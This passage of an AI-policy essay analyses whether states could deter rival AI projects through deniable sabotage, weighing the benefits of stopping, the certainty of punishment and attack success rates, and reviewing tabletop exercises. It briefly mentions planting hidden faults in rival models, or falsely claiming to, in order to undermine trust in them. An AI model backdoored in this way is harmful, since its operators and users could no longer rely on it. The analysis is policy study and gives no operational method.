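A demand tied to a particular breach is much harder to convey. Suppose a company automates most of its research, opens a new data centre and starts a military contract in one month, and then one of its buildings burns down. If the company suspects sabotage, it still has to guess which of the three steps provoked the attack, or whether a competitor set the fire for commercial reasons. Several attacks that each followed a similar step might reveal a pattern, but by then the company would have learned how to defend itself.

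The saboteur's government could announce a red line in advance and still deny every attack. The owner would then know roughly what to stop doing. But other governments, competitors and activists could use the announcement to disguise their own attacks, so an owner that complied might still be attacked. Denying sabotage therefore reduces *H*, the benefit of stopping, because much of that benefit is the assurance of being left alone, which a government can't openly give while denying its attacks. It also makes *D* less certain, since the owner doesn't know who would punish it or how severely.

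An attacker that wants to stay anonymous is also limited to small operations, the least useful part of the threat. In *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?*, Egel, Tarini and colleagues (2023) find much the same trade-off between scale and secrecy as Rovner and colleagues. Lowering *p* below 10 per cent would require near-total success from operations small enough to deny. Egel and colleagues also conclude that better defences are likely to be the only way to make such threats less effective. An owner who accepts this will spend money on security rather than on negotiations with a government that denies involvement.

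Claiming to have sabotaged an AI project might sometimes work better than sabotaging it. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden faults in American models, or merely say that it had. Either might stop the United States from trusting its own AI with military work, which would reduce the value of winning the AI race. But a false claim would be easier to dismiss if it were anonymous.

Secrecy does help an owner that wants to concede. Delaney notes that the American government could slow down while citing its own safety concerns, to avoid appearing to submit to China. This is easier if China has not boasted about an attack. If China explained its demand in a private message, it would be admitting some involvement, but only to its victim.

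### A treaty violator, a non-member and a great power

A state that breaks a treaty already knows what it must not do. It can end the dispute by returning to the rules and letting inspectors confirm it, and it may recover the benefits of membership. It therefore gains more from stopping than most project owners would, so even fairly unreliable sabotage could persuade it. But the treaty would also let members accuse the violator openly and impose agreed penalties. Secret sabotage adds little to these measures beyond delaying the project, unless members learned of the breach from a spy they want to protect. If the violator discovered the sabotage, it could present itself as the victim and question the other members' good faith.

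A state outside the treaty has made no promise, so the members have to tell it what they want and offer it something for joining. If it is small, depends on imported chips and has only one or two suitable data centres, saboteurs might defeat nearly every attempt. It could then conclude that continuing was hopeless, even without knowing who was responsible. Deniable coercion is best suited to this case. In Sytsma's model, falling costs steadily increase the number of actors for whom a dangerous capability is worth acquiring, so this situation probably will not last. The saboteurs would have to watch more projects, and each new project would be cheaper to repeat than the one before.

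Nearly every term in the formula is unfavourable to a saboteur whose target is a great power. A great power can pay for repeated attempts, expects more from success and has plenty of spare computing power. It can also retaliate, so it may doubt that anyone would dare to attack on the necessary scale. The saboteur's best hope is that the great power never wanted dominance very much. Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that China might offer to limit its own AI in exchange. Both would encourage the United States to accept a settlement, but they depend more on open bargaining and a fear of war than on covert sabotage of data centres.

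The saboteur's own position in AI matters too. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia also has less AI development of its own to give up in return. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might even prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

### What happens in tabletop exercises

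Nobody has observed a state deciding whether to give up an AI project under threat of sabotage. The closest evidence comes from the tabletop exercises mentioned earlier, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which secret sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. This matches the calculation for attacks that succeed sometimes but not almost every time. It also fits the point about relative position, because the lead doesn't change when two rivals delay each other equally.

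The exercises are very weak evidence. MIRI's author calls them "obviously a limited sample" and gives no count of games or sabotage attempts. The players also risk nothing by continuing the AI project, while a real president would have to consider the risk of war.

The games are an even weaker test of deterrence, since the players had already begun to race and sabotage each other, which the proposal is meant to prevent. Organisers could test the proposal by giving some players, but not others, a credible offer of mutual inspection before the race begins. They could also vary how often sabotage succeeds and whether the attacker has to admit it, and then count how many players choose not to start racing.
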